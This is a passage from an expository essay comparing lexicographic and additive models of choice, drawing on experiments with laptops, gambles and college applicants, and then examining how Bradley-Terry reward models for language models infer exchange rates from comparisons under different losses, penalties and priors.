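This is the lexical order, with death first and headache last. The weighted sum agrees with it on all 28 pairs of programmes, so even a learner who observed every possible choice could not tell which rule the official uses. A complete record rules out the weights 5, 4 and 2, because it includes the choice between 100 and 011. It cannot rule out any weights where the first exceeds the sum of the other two and the second exceeds the third.

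The exchange rate again need not be high. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, preventing a death is worth only as much as preventing four headaches, so the official would let someone die to prevent five headaches. But none of the eight programmes prevents more than one headache. To distinguish her from a lexical official, the learner would have to offer other options, such as gambles or programmes that prevent several headaches.

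A weighted sum can reproduce a lexicographic order over any number of yes/no attributes. Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, credit Martignon and Hoffrage with proving that it does so whenever each weight exceeds the sum of all the later ones. Descending powers of two always meet this condition. Psychologists call weights that meet it noncompensatory, because no combination of lower attributes can make up for a loss on a higher one.

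Kohli and Jedidi extend this to attributes with any finite number of levels. Let attribute *k* have weight $w_k$, let $m_k$ be the smallest gap between two of its levels, and let $R_k$ be the gap between its highest and lowest. With the attributes in order of importance, a weighted sum reproduces the lexical order over all possible options exactly when

$$w_k m_k > \sum_{j>k} w_j R_j \quad \text{for every } k.$$

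The smallest improvement in one attribute must outweigh the largest possible combined loss on all lower attributes. This is the *M*/*m* argument applied to every possible option instead of only the recorded ones.

Schmitt and Martignon use this equivalence to work out how many comparisons a learner needs. The number of examples needed to get close to the best rule in a class grows in proportion to the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of comparisons for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. They allow the learner to choose both the order of the attributes and which value of each attribute is better, and prove that the dimension is exactly *n*. To show that it is no higher, they rewrite every lexicographic rule as a weighted sum with powers of two as weights, and use the known dimension of weighted sums.

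### Comparing lexicographic and additive models of shoppers

A fairer test compares the two kinds of model on the same choices. Kohli and Jedidi asked 69 MBA students to rate 16 hypothetical laptops from 1 to 100. The laptops differed in price, memory, brand, processor speed and hard-drive size. Kohli and Jedidi turned each student's ratings into pairwise comparisons, then fitted an additive model (a weighted sum over attribute levels) and four lexicographic ones. They found the lexicographic rules with a greedy algorithm much like Schmitt and Martignon's.

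The standard lexicographic model compares options one attribute at a time. A "satisficing" version treats some levels of an attribute as equally good, as when a buyer doesn't mind whether a laptop is a Dell or a Compaq. A "binary" version ranks individual levels instead of whole attributes, so a buyer can put Dell first, then price, and then prefer Compaq to an unbranded machine. The fourth model combines the satisficing and binary versions.

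Kohli and Jedidi measured fit with Kendall's tau, which is 1 minus twice the share of pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. They also assigned each student to one model.

| Model | Average tau, all 69 students | Students assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.90 | 23 |
| Binary and satisficing | 0.86 | 1 |
| Satisficing | 0.84 | 28 |
| Binary | 0.78 | 3 |
| Standard lexicographic | 0.75 | 14 |

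On average, the standard lexicographic model got one pair in eight wrong, and the additive model got one in twenty wrong. Even so, Kohli and Jedidi conclude that two-thirds of the students (46) used some kind of lexicographic rule. When they held out one laptop at a time and predicted its comparisons with the rest, the average tau for those students was 0.78 with the lexicographic models and 0.77 with the additive model.

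The two-thirds figure depends heavily on how they assigned models to students. They explain that a lexicographic model can never fit better than the best additive model, because some additive model always reproduces it. They therefore assigned a student to the additive model only if it fitted significantly better than the most general lexicographic one, and counted a statistical tie as lexicographic. Under this rule, a student with noncompensatory weights is labelled lexicographic however much data there is, and an ordinary additive student may be too when there is little data.

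Their simulations show how often the second error can happen. With eight attributes and 20 per cent of comparisons reversed, the procedure identified only 35 per cent of additive buyers from 24 product profiles, 65 per cent from 32 profiles and all of them from 64. With five attributes and 24 profiles, it misclassified 45 per cent of additive buyers at the same error rate and 15 per cent when only 5 per cent of comparisons were reversed. But in every condition it identified at least 95 per cent of buyers who used the standard lexicographic rule. The students rated only 16 laptops, fewer than in any of these simulations, so the real share of lexicographic buyers could be well below two-thirds.

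The comparison gives better evidence that some students did not use a lexicographic rule than that others did. For the 23 students assigned to the additive model, that model had an average tau of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for the most general lexicographic model. Those students' ratings are hard to explain by any of the four lexicographic rules. For the other 46, a lexicographic rule describes their choices about as well as a weighted sum does, over the range of laptops they saw. Prices ran from $1,999 to $2,895. A student who always put a Dell above an unbranded machine showed that the brand was worth more than $896 to her, but she might still have given it up to save $2,000. Kohli and Jedidi acknowledge that the order of attributes depends on the range of levels, and that "absurdly high prices" might change it.

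An additive model can also do worse in such a test because of how its weights are estimated. Kohli and Jedidi used LINMAP, a method that assumes the sizes of utility differences are meaningful. Given error-free comparisons from a simulated lexicographic buyer, it identified the most important attribute but gave every other attribute zero weight. In the theorem by Chambers and colleagues, Alice's estimates of Bob's preference converge to the same kind of answer. Weights that reproduced the buyer's comparisons existed, but LINMAP did not find them, so a poor score for a fitted additive model doesn't show that every weighted sum fits poorly.

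Better prediction by a lexicographic rule also doesn't show that anyone has lexical preferences. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, compared logistic regression, a standard additive method, with a version of take-the-best that allows for errors. Take-the-best was more accurate on three of four benchmark datasets, including one on the populations of cities and one on professors' salaries. Which of two cities is larger is not a matter of preference, and a lexicographic rule can predict it well simply because a few cues carry most of the information.

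Peltola and colleagues also simulated an agent whose values were a weighted sum but who answered comparisons by take-the-best, treating small differences as ties. A learner that assumed the answers came directly from the weighted sum would misjudge the weights, so they built take-the-best into the learner's model of the agent. People might answer the same way to save effort, so even perfectly lexical answers could come from someone who would accept a trade-off after more thought.

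## Choices between gambles: lexicographic rules that finite data can reject

A threshold model, or lexicographic semiorder, is a lexicographic rule that treats differences below a set size as ties. Someone who follows such a rule may prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*. No utility function can reproduce this cycle, so a few choices can show that a person is not maximising one. A strict lexical priority never produces a cycle either. Most people in the experiments below made choices that no threshold model with the obvious attributes could explain.

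### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to produce a cycle. Each pays the amount shown or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| *b* | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| *c* | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| *d* | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| *e* | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Suppose someone cares most about the chance of winning but ignores differences smaller than 2/24. Neighbouring gambles then tie on chance, so she chooses by payoff and takes *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, *c* over *d* and *d* over *e*. But *a* and *e* differ by 4/24, so she takes *e* over *a*. A utility function would have to give *a* a higher number than *e* and also a lower one. (The model in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* also uses thresholds and allows cycles.)

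Tversky showed the chances as sectors of a disc, without numbers, so that small differences were hard to judge. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who mostly chose the higher payoff between neighbouring gambles but took *e* over *a*. They faced every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. One of them chose *a* over *b* 75 per cent of the time, *b* over *c* 85 per cent, *c* over *d* 80 per cent and *d* over *e* 85 per cent, but *a* over *e* only 15 per cent. Six of the eight had a cycle in their majority choices. Another participant explained that he took the higher payoff when two gambles were close and the higher chance when they were far apart. He did not think this could make his preferences intransitive, but he wasn't sure.

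Researchers have disagreed about how many of these cycles are real, because people sometimes answer the same question differently. Tversky tested for this and found significant cycles in five of the eight participants. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) recount that Iverson and Falmagne found an error in his test in 1985, and that only one participant failed the corrected version. Using newer methods, Ranyard and colleagues put the number at three.

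Majority choices can also form a cycle when a person's preferences are always transitive but change from one occasion to the next. If she ranks three gambles *abc*, *bca* and *cab* equally often, she chooses *a* over *b* two-thirds of the time, and likewise *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*. In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was lacking.

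Changing preferences cannot explain every pattern, though. Any transitive ranking that puts *a* above *d* and *d* above *e* also puts *a* above *e*. The participant with the 15 per cent figure chose *a* over *d* 45 per cent of the time and *d* over *e* 85 per cent, so if his preferences had merely changed between such rankings, he would have chosen *a* over *e* at least 30 per cent of the time. With 20 trials per pair, chance could account for some of the gap, but Ranyard and colleagues cite a Bayesian analysis that found strong evidence against changing preferences as the explanation for him and two others.

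### Trade-offs that produce cycles

A cycle rules out every utility function, including every weighted sum, but not every kind of trade-off. Tversky pointed out that people might compare two gambles one attribute at a time and weigh the differences against each other. Suppose that when two of his gambles are *n* steps apart in the table, the payoff difference outweighs the difference in chance by 5 − 2*n*. This is positive for one or two steps and negative for three or four. Someone who compares gambles this way therefore takes *a* over *b*, *b* over *d*, and *d* over *a*, even though she uses all the information and lets a large enough advantage on one attribute make up for a loss on the other. A threshold model that ignores differences in chance of up to two steps predicts the same preferences.

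The two rules may still differ in how often a person makes each choice. If she follows the threshold rule with a fixed threshold and fixed error rates, she should choose the higher payoff at one rate when the difference is below the threshold and at another when it is above. If she weighs the differences, the rate should fall gradually as the gambles get further apart. The participant described above chose the higher payoff 81 per cent of the time when the gambles were one step apart, 65 per cent at two steps, 43 per cent at three and 15 per cent at four. This pattern looks more like weighing, although a threshold that varied between trials could also produce a gradual fall. Ranyard and colleagues fitted both rules to Tversky's data and four replications. The weighing rule fitted significantly better than the threshold rule for about a fifth of participants.

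### Birnbaum's four tests

Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, looked for predictions shared by all threshold models, whatever their thresholds and order of attributes. His two-prize gambles had three attributes: the lower prize, the higher prize and the chance of winning the higher one. To find choices where threshold models were likely to fail, he used a rival model in which a gamble's value is a weighted average of its prizes, with extra weight on the lower one. He took its parameters from earlier studies.

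He was particularly interested in the priority heuristic, which Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed in 2006 as a model of choice without trade-offs. For gambles like these, it works as follows:

1. If the lower prizes differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize in either gamble, choose the gamble with the better lower prize. The tenth is rounded to a number such as 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20.
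2. Otherwise, if the chances differ by at least 0.1, choose the gamble with the smaller chance of its lower prize.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the better higher prize.

Birnbaum objects that the first step already involves a trade-off, because a $10 difference between the lower prizes decides the choice when the largest prize is $100 but not when it is $1,000.

Birnbaum's first test is of what he calls priority dominance. If the most important attribute decides a choice, changing the other attributes should never reverse it. He asked 238 students to choose between a 10 per cent chance of $100 (otherwise nothing) and a 10 per cent chance of $98 (otherwise $20). They also chose between a 99 per cent chance of $100 (otherwise nothing) and a 10 per cent chance of $22 (otherwise $20). The lower prizes differ by $20 in both choices, so someone who takes the safer gamble in the first because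 of its lower prize must also take the safer gamble in the second. Under the rival model, the first two gambles are worth about $12 and $29 and the second two about $64 and $20, so it predicts a switch. The students made each choice twice, and 195 took the safer gamble both times in the first choice, while 175 took the riskier gamble both times in the second.

A student who put the higher prize first might also switch, because the higher prizes differ by only $2 in the first choice but by $78 in the second. Birnbaum therefore added choices that tested the other possible priorities, for a total of eight choices. He worked out the predictions of 480 combinations of attribute order and thresholds, which allow only 22 of the 256 possible patterns of answers. Of the 119 students who gave the same eight answers twice, 96 matched the one pattern that the rival predicted, and 15 matched one of the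 22. Only four matched the priority heuristic.

The second test asks whether two changes that are each too small to reverse a choice can reverse it together. Birnbaum gave 242 students these choices:

| Riskier gamble | Safer gamble | Chose safer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of $100, otherwise $50 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $50 | 11% |
| 10% chance of $100, otherwise $50 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $50 | 33% |
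| 90% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $10 | 22% |
| 10% chance of $100, otherwise $0 | 50% chance of $51, otherwise $10 | 79% |

The second row makes the riskier gamble less likely to pay $100, the third makes its lower prize worse than the safer gamble's, and the fourth does both. Under a threshold model, a single attribute decides the fourth choice. If that attribute favours the safer gamble, it already did so in the second or third row. Under a trade-off, two small disadvantages can together reverse the choice. 99 students took the riskier gamble in the first three rows and the safer one in the fourth, which no threshold model allows. Eight students gave the answers that the priority heuristic predicts.

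This result also counts against the idea that people switch between threshold models from one choice to the next. Every such model that predicts the safer gamble in the fourth row also predicts it in the second or third, so if people did switch, the safer gamble's share in the fourth row could be at most 33 + 22 = 55 per cent.

The evidence for integration was weaker when Birnbaum varied the lower and higher prizes together. The rival model predicted the answers of 92 students, but 80 chose as though the higher prize took priority over the lower one. Birnbaum considers this his least convincing test of integration. He cites an improved version in *Dimension integration* (Birnbaum and LaCroix, 2008), which found stronger evidence that people combine the two prizes.

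In the third test, 153 students chose between a gamble paying $95 or $5 and one paying $55 or $20. The chance of the higher prize was always the same in both gambles. A lexicographic rule ignores any attribute on which the options tie, so changing this shared chance should not affect the students' choices. Expected utility multiplies each prize by its probability, so the change should affect them. As the chance rose from 1 to 10, 50, 90 and 99 per cent, the share choosing the $55 gamble fell from 83 to 71, 49, 22 and 17 per cent. A weighted sum of the three attributes and the rule that adds separately weighed differences also fail this test. The students' choices suggest a trade-off in which the chance of a prize affects how much the prize counts.

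The fourth test was for cycles. Birnbaum had 266 students choose between pairs of three gambles: a 70 per cent chance of $100, a 78 per cent chance of $50 and an 85 per cent chance of $25, each otherwise paying nothing. According to the priority heuristic, people should take the $100 gamble over the $50 one and the $50 gamble over the $25 one, because the chances differ by less than 0.1, but take the $25 gamble over the $100 one, because those chances differ by 0.15. In that last pair, 84 per cent took the $100 gamble. Eighteen students made the predicted cycle with these gambles and nine with a near copy of them, but nobody made it both times.

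With another set of three gambles, 41 of 242 students made the predicted cycle, but Birnbaum, using a statistical model, attributed all of these cycles to random error. In his experiment with Tversky's gambles, 14 of 361 people repeated the predicted cycle. Their results may differ partly because Tversky, unlike Birnbaum, had selected participants who seemed likely to produce cycles.

Only the test for cycles could have favoured threshold models over utility models. In the other three tests, trade-offs could also produce any answers that a threshold model allowed.

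### The defence of the priority heuristic

Brandstätter and his co-authors reported that the heuristic predicted most majority choices in several published datasets. Birnbaum replies that they left out data on which it did badly and did not estimate the rival models' parameters from the data. When he estimated those parameters on the datasets they had used, the rival models fitted at least as well as the heuristic. Birnbaum (2008) adds that the heuristic predicted fewer than half of the majority choices in three earlier studies.

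The heuristic's proponents had noticed in 2006 that it was inaccurate when one gamble's expected value was more than twice the other's. Excluding such choices would remove many of its failures, including the choice between a 99 per cent chance of $100 and a gamble worth about $20. But in the third test, the share choosing the $55 gamble fell from 71 to 22 per cent between two choices that would both remain. In the second row of the table above, 67 per cent of students took the riskier gamble, contrary to the heuristic, although the expected values differed by only 9 per cent.

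In their 2008 reply, Brandstätter and his co-authors gave Austrian participants some earlier choices between gambles of nearly equal expected value. According to Birnbaum, the heuristic again predicted fewer than half of the majority choices. Restricting the heuristic to such gambles also makes the theory less simple, because if people compare expected values before deciding whether to use it, they have already weighed prizes by their probabilities.

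### Strict priorities

A strict lexical priority has no threshold, so it is transitive. Someone who always puts the chance of winning first ranks Tversky's gambles in the order *e*, *d*, *c*, *b*, *a*, which is also their order by expected value. A test for cycles cannot distinguish this person from someone who maximises expected value.

Cycles rule out a strict priority for either chance or payoff, as well as a utility function. A person who takes *a* over *b* gives up a 1/24 chance of winning for an extra 25 cents, which a strict priority for chance forbids. If she then takes *e* over *a*, she cannot have a strict priority for payoff either.

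Birnbaum's other tests can also refute a strict priority. Some of his 480 combinations use thresholds smaller than any difference he offered, so they predict the same choices as strict orders. The 96 students who matched the rival model therefore violated every strict order of the three attributes. But if they had matched a strict order, a steep enough trade-off would have fitted their answers equally well, because of the same asymmetry between accepted and refused trades. In another of Birnbaum's tests, 62 of 242 students always preferred an even chance of $50 or $49 to a gamble that might pay nothing, even when the gamble had a 90 per cent chance of paying $100. They may have given the lower prize strict priority, or they may just have been very cautious.

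### Criteria chosen after the fact

Birnbaum could reject threshold models because he had fixed the three attributes in advance. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) shows that if the analyst may choose the criteria after seeing the data, such a model can reproduce any choices from a finite or countable set of options that satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, which is the consistency condition from Fishburn's exercise, a person who chooses *x* from a menu containing *y* never chooses *y* from a menu containing *x*.

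The proof creates one criterion for each option. The criterion for *x* gives *x* a score of 1, gives −1 to every option that the person ever rejected in favour of *x*, and gives 0 to the rest. Only differences greater than 1 count, so the criterion can eliminate an option only if it scores −1 while *x* is on the menu. For a person who chooses *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, the criteria are:

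| Criterion | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Score of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Third | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The first criterion ranks *a* above *b*. It treats *b* and *c* as tied, so the second criterion applies and ranks *b* above *c*. The first two criteria treat *a* and *c* as tied, so the third applies and ranks *c* above *a*.

The same method works for larger menus. Suppose the person chooses *x* from some menu. An earlier criterion, belonging to another option *y*, could eliminate *x* only if *y* were also on the menu and she had chosen *y* over *x* elsewhere. The axiom forbids this combination. So *x* remains until its own criterion is applied, and that criterion eliminates everything else.

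If the data contain only pairwise choices, with one answer per pair, they cannot violate the axiom. Manzini and Mariotti's result therefore applies to every set of such choices, including those of the 96 students who contradicted all 480 of Birnbaum's combinations. A list with one criterion per gamble would reproduce the students' answers but predict nothing about new gambles.

Choices from larger menus can still refute a threshold model with freely chosen criteria. Suppose someone chooses *x* over *y* and *x* over *z* in pairs, but chooses *y* when all three are available. The first criterion that separates any of the three cannot eliminate *x*, because *x* would then lose one of the pairs. It cannot eliminate *y*, which the person chose from the full menu. If it eliminates only *z*, the remaining criteria must select *x* over *y*, as they did in the pair, so no list of criteria fits all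 three choices.

A single criterion can also contain a trade-off, just like a tree node with several attributes. Manzini and Mariotti's example is an index that combines a house's price and location. A claim that someone chooses lexicographically is therefore testable only if it specifies the criteria before the choices are made. Tversky recognised that one person might think of a gamble in terms of its odds and stakes and another in terms of its mean, variance and skewness, so he displayed his gambles in a way that encouraged people to think about odds and stakes.

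Whether a threshold model predicts cycles depends on the threshold. In Tversky's gambles, someone who ignores differences of up to 4/24 in the probability of winning always chooses by payoff, while someone who notices differences of 1/24 always chooses by probability. Both make transitive choices, so transitivity is no evidence against a threshold model unless its proponent specifies the threshold.

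In his second experiment, Tversky asked 36 students to choose between pairs of fictional college applicants, described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. For the 15 who seemed to ignore small differences in ability, he estimated how large a difference had to be before it mattered. About two weeks later, he showed them new applicants whose differences in ability fell on either side of those thresholds. Cycles appeared in 31 per cent of the sets of three applicants, compared with 30 per cent expected under the threshold model and 20 per cent under a transitive model that allowed for errors. Because Tversky had set the thresholds before this session, a low rate of cycles would have counted against his model.

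## Reward models trained on comparisons that never show a trade

Developers often train language models on comparisons in which people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to score answers to fit these picks, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. Even if nobody in the comparisons ever gives up any of a greater good for a lesser one, the reward model will usually still have a finite exchange rate between the two. That rate depends on how the developer fitted the model.

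### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also apply to chess ratings. If answers *A* and *B* have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers *A* is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If two options have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If one reward is higher by 1, that option's chance is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 5, more than 99 per cent. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change these probabilities. Training minimises the sum of −log σ(gap) over all comparisons, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

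We can apply the model to the official by giving each programme the reward *ag* + *bs*, where *g* is deaths prevented and *s* is headaches relieved. Her exchange rate is then *a*/*b*. Doubling both weights leaves the rate unchanged but makes her choices more predictable.

Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) that most preference tuning of language models uses Bradley-Terry models. The usual design is a language model with an added layer that outputs one number per answer. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) also calls this approach typical and traces it to two 2022 projects, InstructGPT and HH-RLHF.

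*CDRRM* (2026) describes a shift towards generative reward models, which write a critique or reasoning when they judge an answer, though Lambert reports that these tend to do worse than existing reward models on standard evaluations. Other developers score answers against a rubric, or list of criteria. The formula in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) is again a weighted sum, with a weight for each criterion's score. With pass/fail criteria and weights such as 4, 2 and 1, it would rank answers lexically.

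### Lexical priorities as limits of logit models

Economists call the same formula a logit model when it covers menus of any size. The probability of choosing an option is $e^{v}$ for that option divided by the sum of $e^{v}$ over the whole menu, where *v* is an option's value. In *Mixed Logit and Pure Characteristics Models*, Lu and Saito (2021) work out which patterns of choice a sequence of logit models can approach. They let *v* be any polynomial in the options' characteristics up to a fixed degree, which includes weighted sums.

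They prove that the limits are exactly the "lexicographic-logit" models. In such a model, a person compares options by a list of polynomials, moving to the next one only if the options tie. If options still tie at the end of the list, she chooses among them with logit probabilities. An ordinary logit model is the special case where the list is empty, and a strict lexical priority is the case where the list leaves no ties.

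The proof derives the order from a sequence of logit models whose choice probabilities converge. If the weights stay bounded, some subsequence of the models converges to an ordinary logit model. Otherwise, dividing each weight vector by its length gives a direction, and some subsequence of these directions converges. The limiting direction settles every comparison in which it scores the options differently, because the gaps in value grow without limit. When it scores them equally, only the part of the weights perpendicular to it matters. Lu and Saito repeat the argument on that part, and it ends after finitely many rounds because each round uses up one dimension.

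In their example, both goods range from 0 to 1 and the *n*th model has weights $(n^2, n)$, so its exchange rate is *n*. Given a choice between (0.1, 0) and (0, 1), the lexical official chooses (0.1, 0). The model's gap in value between the two is $0.1n^2 - n$. At *n* = 5 the gap is −2.5, and the model chooses (0.1, 0) only 8 per cent of the time. At *n* = 10 the gap is zero. At *n* = 20 it is 20, and the model chooses (0, 1) about twice in a billion times. When two options tie on the greater good, the gap is *n* times the difference in the lesser good, which also grows without limit. Both weights have to grow because, with weights (*n*, 1), the model would put the greater good first in the limit but still make logit errors whenever the options tied on it.

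Lu and Saito define convergence to mean that, for each menu, the choice probabilities approach those of the limit. No single *n* works for every menu, since the *n*th model still prefers (0, 1) to (*d*, 0) whenever *d* is below 1/*n*. But a finite dataset contains only finitely many menus. Suppose a learner plans to record 1,000 choices. For each menu, a large enough *n* makes the chance of departing from the lexical choice less than one in a million, and the largest of these values of *n* works for all of them. That logit model then reproduces the lexical official's entire record with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent, so no statistical test on the record could reliably distinguish the model from the official.

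In the theorem by Chambers and colleagues, increasingly steep trade-offs converged to a preference for the higher-priority good alone. Their definition of convergence loses the tie-breaking because it treats preferences as close when they agree on nearby options, whereas convergence on each menu preserves it.

### Fitting the three choices

The official's three choices had differences (1, −10), (1, −100) and (0, 1), and any exchange rate above 100 fits them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the likelihood of these choices has no maximum. If a set of weights gives each chosen option the higher reward, doubling the weights widens every gap in reward and makes all three choices more probable. The likelihood approaches 1 as the weights grow but never reaches it. This happens whenever the data contain no reversals, meaning that some set of weights gets every comparison right.

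Although the weights never converge, their ratio can. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove this for gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For such data, with a small enough step size and no penalty on large weights, the direction of the weights converges to the maximum-margin direction from any starting point. For weights of a given length, this direction makes the smallest gap as large as possible.

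Each comparison affects the weights in proportion to the probability the model still gives to the wrong answer. As the weights grow, this probability shrinks much faster for comparisons with large reward gaps, until only those with the smallest gaps matter.

To find the direction for the official, we look for the shortest weight vector (*a*, *b*) that makes every gap at least 1. The third choice requires *b* ≥ 1, and the second requires *a* ≥ 1 + 100*b*, so the shortest vector is (101, 1). The learned exchange rate therefore tends to 101 headaches per death, just above the tested range.

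The 1 in 101 comes from the choice between programmes that tie on deaths, even though such a choice gives no information about the official's rate. If those programmes had differed by 50 headaches instead of one, the limit would have been 150, and if they had differed by 1,000, it would have been 1,100.

The direction converges only logarithmically in the number of steps, so reaching the limit takes a long time. If gradient descent starts from zero weights, every gap is zero and all three comparisons contribute equally to the first step. That step points along their sum, (2, −109), which gives relieving headaches a negative weight. With a step size of 0.0005, this weight turns positive only after roughly 400,000 steps. The exchange rate is enormous at that point, then falls to about 106 after about 55 million steps. Developers rarely train for nearly that long. Lambert notes that they usually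 go through the comparisons only once, to avoid overfitting.

Many developers also penalise large weights, for example by adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2)$ to the loss. If λ is very large, the weights stay close to zero and again point along (2, −109), so the model gets the third choice wrong. The weight on headaches is negative whenever λ is above about 0.0017. Just below that value the exchange rate is again very large, and as λ shrinks towards zero the rate approaches 101, in line with an earlier theorem by Rosset and colleagues that Soudry and colleagues describe. Since the rate changes continuously, the learner can get any rate above 101 from the same three choices by picking λ.

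Changing the loss function also changes the answer. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) trains a language model directly on comparisons. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), IPO's inventors wanted to avoid the Bradley-Terry assumption. IPO uses a squared loss that pulls every gap towards the same fixed target, so the weights stay finite. A loss of this kind gives an exchange rate of 4,106 for the official's three choices, whatever the target.

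| Fitting method | Headaches per death |
|---|---|
| Logistic loss, no penalty, unlimited training | 101 |
| Logistic loss, λ = 0.00046 | about 200 |
| Logistic loss, λ = 0.00125 | about 1,000 |
| Squared loss with one target for all gaps | 4,106 |
| Logistic loss, λ above about 0.0017 | none (headache relief counts as bad) |

The first four rows all reproduce the official's choices, so the difference between 101 and 4,106 comes from the fitting procedure, not from her. The choice of loss function and optimiser can also matter. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that the maximum-margin result fails for loss functions that shrink too slowly as the gap grows. Soudry and colleagues warn that popular optimisers such as Adam change the direction too.

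There is some reason to prefer the maximum-margin answer. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that many directions can fit the training data but only some predict new data well, and that standard theorems guarantee good predictions for those with a large margin. But these theorems assume that the new data come from the same source as the training data, so they don't cover a choice between one death and 150 headaches if the training data contain no such choice.

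A real reward model is a large neural network that takes text as input, not counts of deaths and headaches. Its exchange rate is implicit in its scores for different answers and could vary from one prompt to another. Outside the tested range, the scores may also reflect what the underlying language model learned from other people's writing before training on any comparisons. That could make its predictions more sensible than those of a model with two weights, but they would still not be evidence about this official.

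### Choices with mistakes

A finite best fit exists once the data contain enough reversals, but developers may not see many. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that chess has far more games than players, while a preference dataset has about as many answers as comparisons. Each answer therefore appears in few comparisons, and a flexible model can often fit nearly all the comparisons, so its predicted probabilities drift towards 1. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats this drift as a common failure and proposes an extra term in the loss that guarantees a finite optimum. As with λ, somebody has to choose the term's strength, which is a drawback for a learner who wants to know the exchange rate.

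Reversals don't necessarily help either. Suppose the official has a strict priority for preventing deaths but presses the wrong button in 1 per cent of her choices, whatever the options. She answers each of the three questions very many times. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model now has finite weights, about (5.5, 0.014), and an exchange rate of about 406. If she errs in only 0.1 per cent of her choices, the exchange rate is about 103. More answers to the same questions would only make these estimates more precise.

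The Bradley-Terry model, however, ties the error rate to the gap in reward. It predicts fewer mistakes when a death is set against 10 headaches than when it is set against 100, but she makes equally many in both cases. When she errs 1 per cent of the time, the fitted model therefore gives headaches a tiny weight. It predicts that when deaths are equal, she will choose to relieve the extra headache only 50.3 per cent of the time, although she did so 99 per cent of the time. A learner who checked this prediction would at least discover that the model was wrong.

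Developers could ask people how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Lambert reports that most discard such ratings, though Meta used them to train Llama 2, requiring a larger gap in reward where the preference was stronger. Meta dropped this requirement for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. The rating scale also has a top, so an official who calls preventing the death "much better" than relieving 100 headaches may give the same rating when there are a million headaches.

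### Putting a prior on the exchange rate

The earlier learner who began with a 10 per cent probability on a lexical priority was using Bayes' rule. If the official makes no mistakes and refuses every offer up to 100 headaches, the rule raises the odds in favour of a lexical priority by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{P(W > 100)},$$

where $P(W > 100)$ is the prior probability, given that she has a finite rate, that it is above 100. This factor is called the Bayes factor.

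Suppose three learners start with even odds on a lexical priority. The first expects finite rates to be low, with an exponential distribution whose mean is 20. She gives a rate above 100 less than a 1 per cent chance, so if the official refuses every offer up to 100, her probability of a lexical priority rises to over 99 per cent. The second gives equal probability to each tenfold range between 1 and a million, and the same refusals take her to 60 per cent. The third extends this range to a trillion and reaches 55 per cent. If the official then refuses every offer up to a million, the second learner becomes certain of a lexical priority because her prior stopped there, while the third reaches only 67 per cent.

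In this calculation, the refusals never count against a lexical priority. If the offers grew without limit and the official refused them all, every learner who gave the priority some probability at the start would eventually become nearly certain of it. But at any finite stage, the prior still determines the conclusion, and the data don't change the relative odds of the untested rates. A learner who thought a rate of 150 was ten times as likely as a rate of a billion still thinks so.

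The penalty λ also acts as a prior. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, explain that a squared penalty in linear regression is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and the same holds for the logistic loss. In the table above, λ = 0.00125 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 28 for each weight, and λ = 0.00046 to about 47. Widening the prior's standard deviation from 28 to 47 would lower the learner's best estimate of the exchange rate from 1,000 to 200.

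Parpart and colleagues use priors to connect regression with simple rules, including take-the-best. Their model makes one copy of the outcome for each attribute and uses every attribute to predict every copy. The prior penalises only the weights that connect an attribute to another attribute's copy. When the prior is very weak, the model is ordinary linear regression. When the prior is infinitely strong, each attribute predicts only its own copy, with a weight that reflects how often that attribute is right by itself. The model then follows the copy with the largest prediction, so it makes the same choice as take-the-best.

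Whether this model becomes lexicographic in the limit depends on the decision rule the researchers attach to it, as well as on the prior. If the model instead counts how many copies favour each option, the same infinitely strong prior produces tallying, which chooses the option that most attributes favour.

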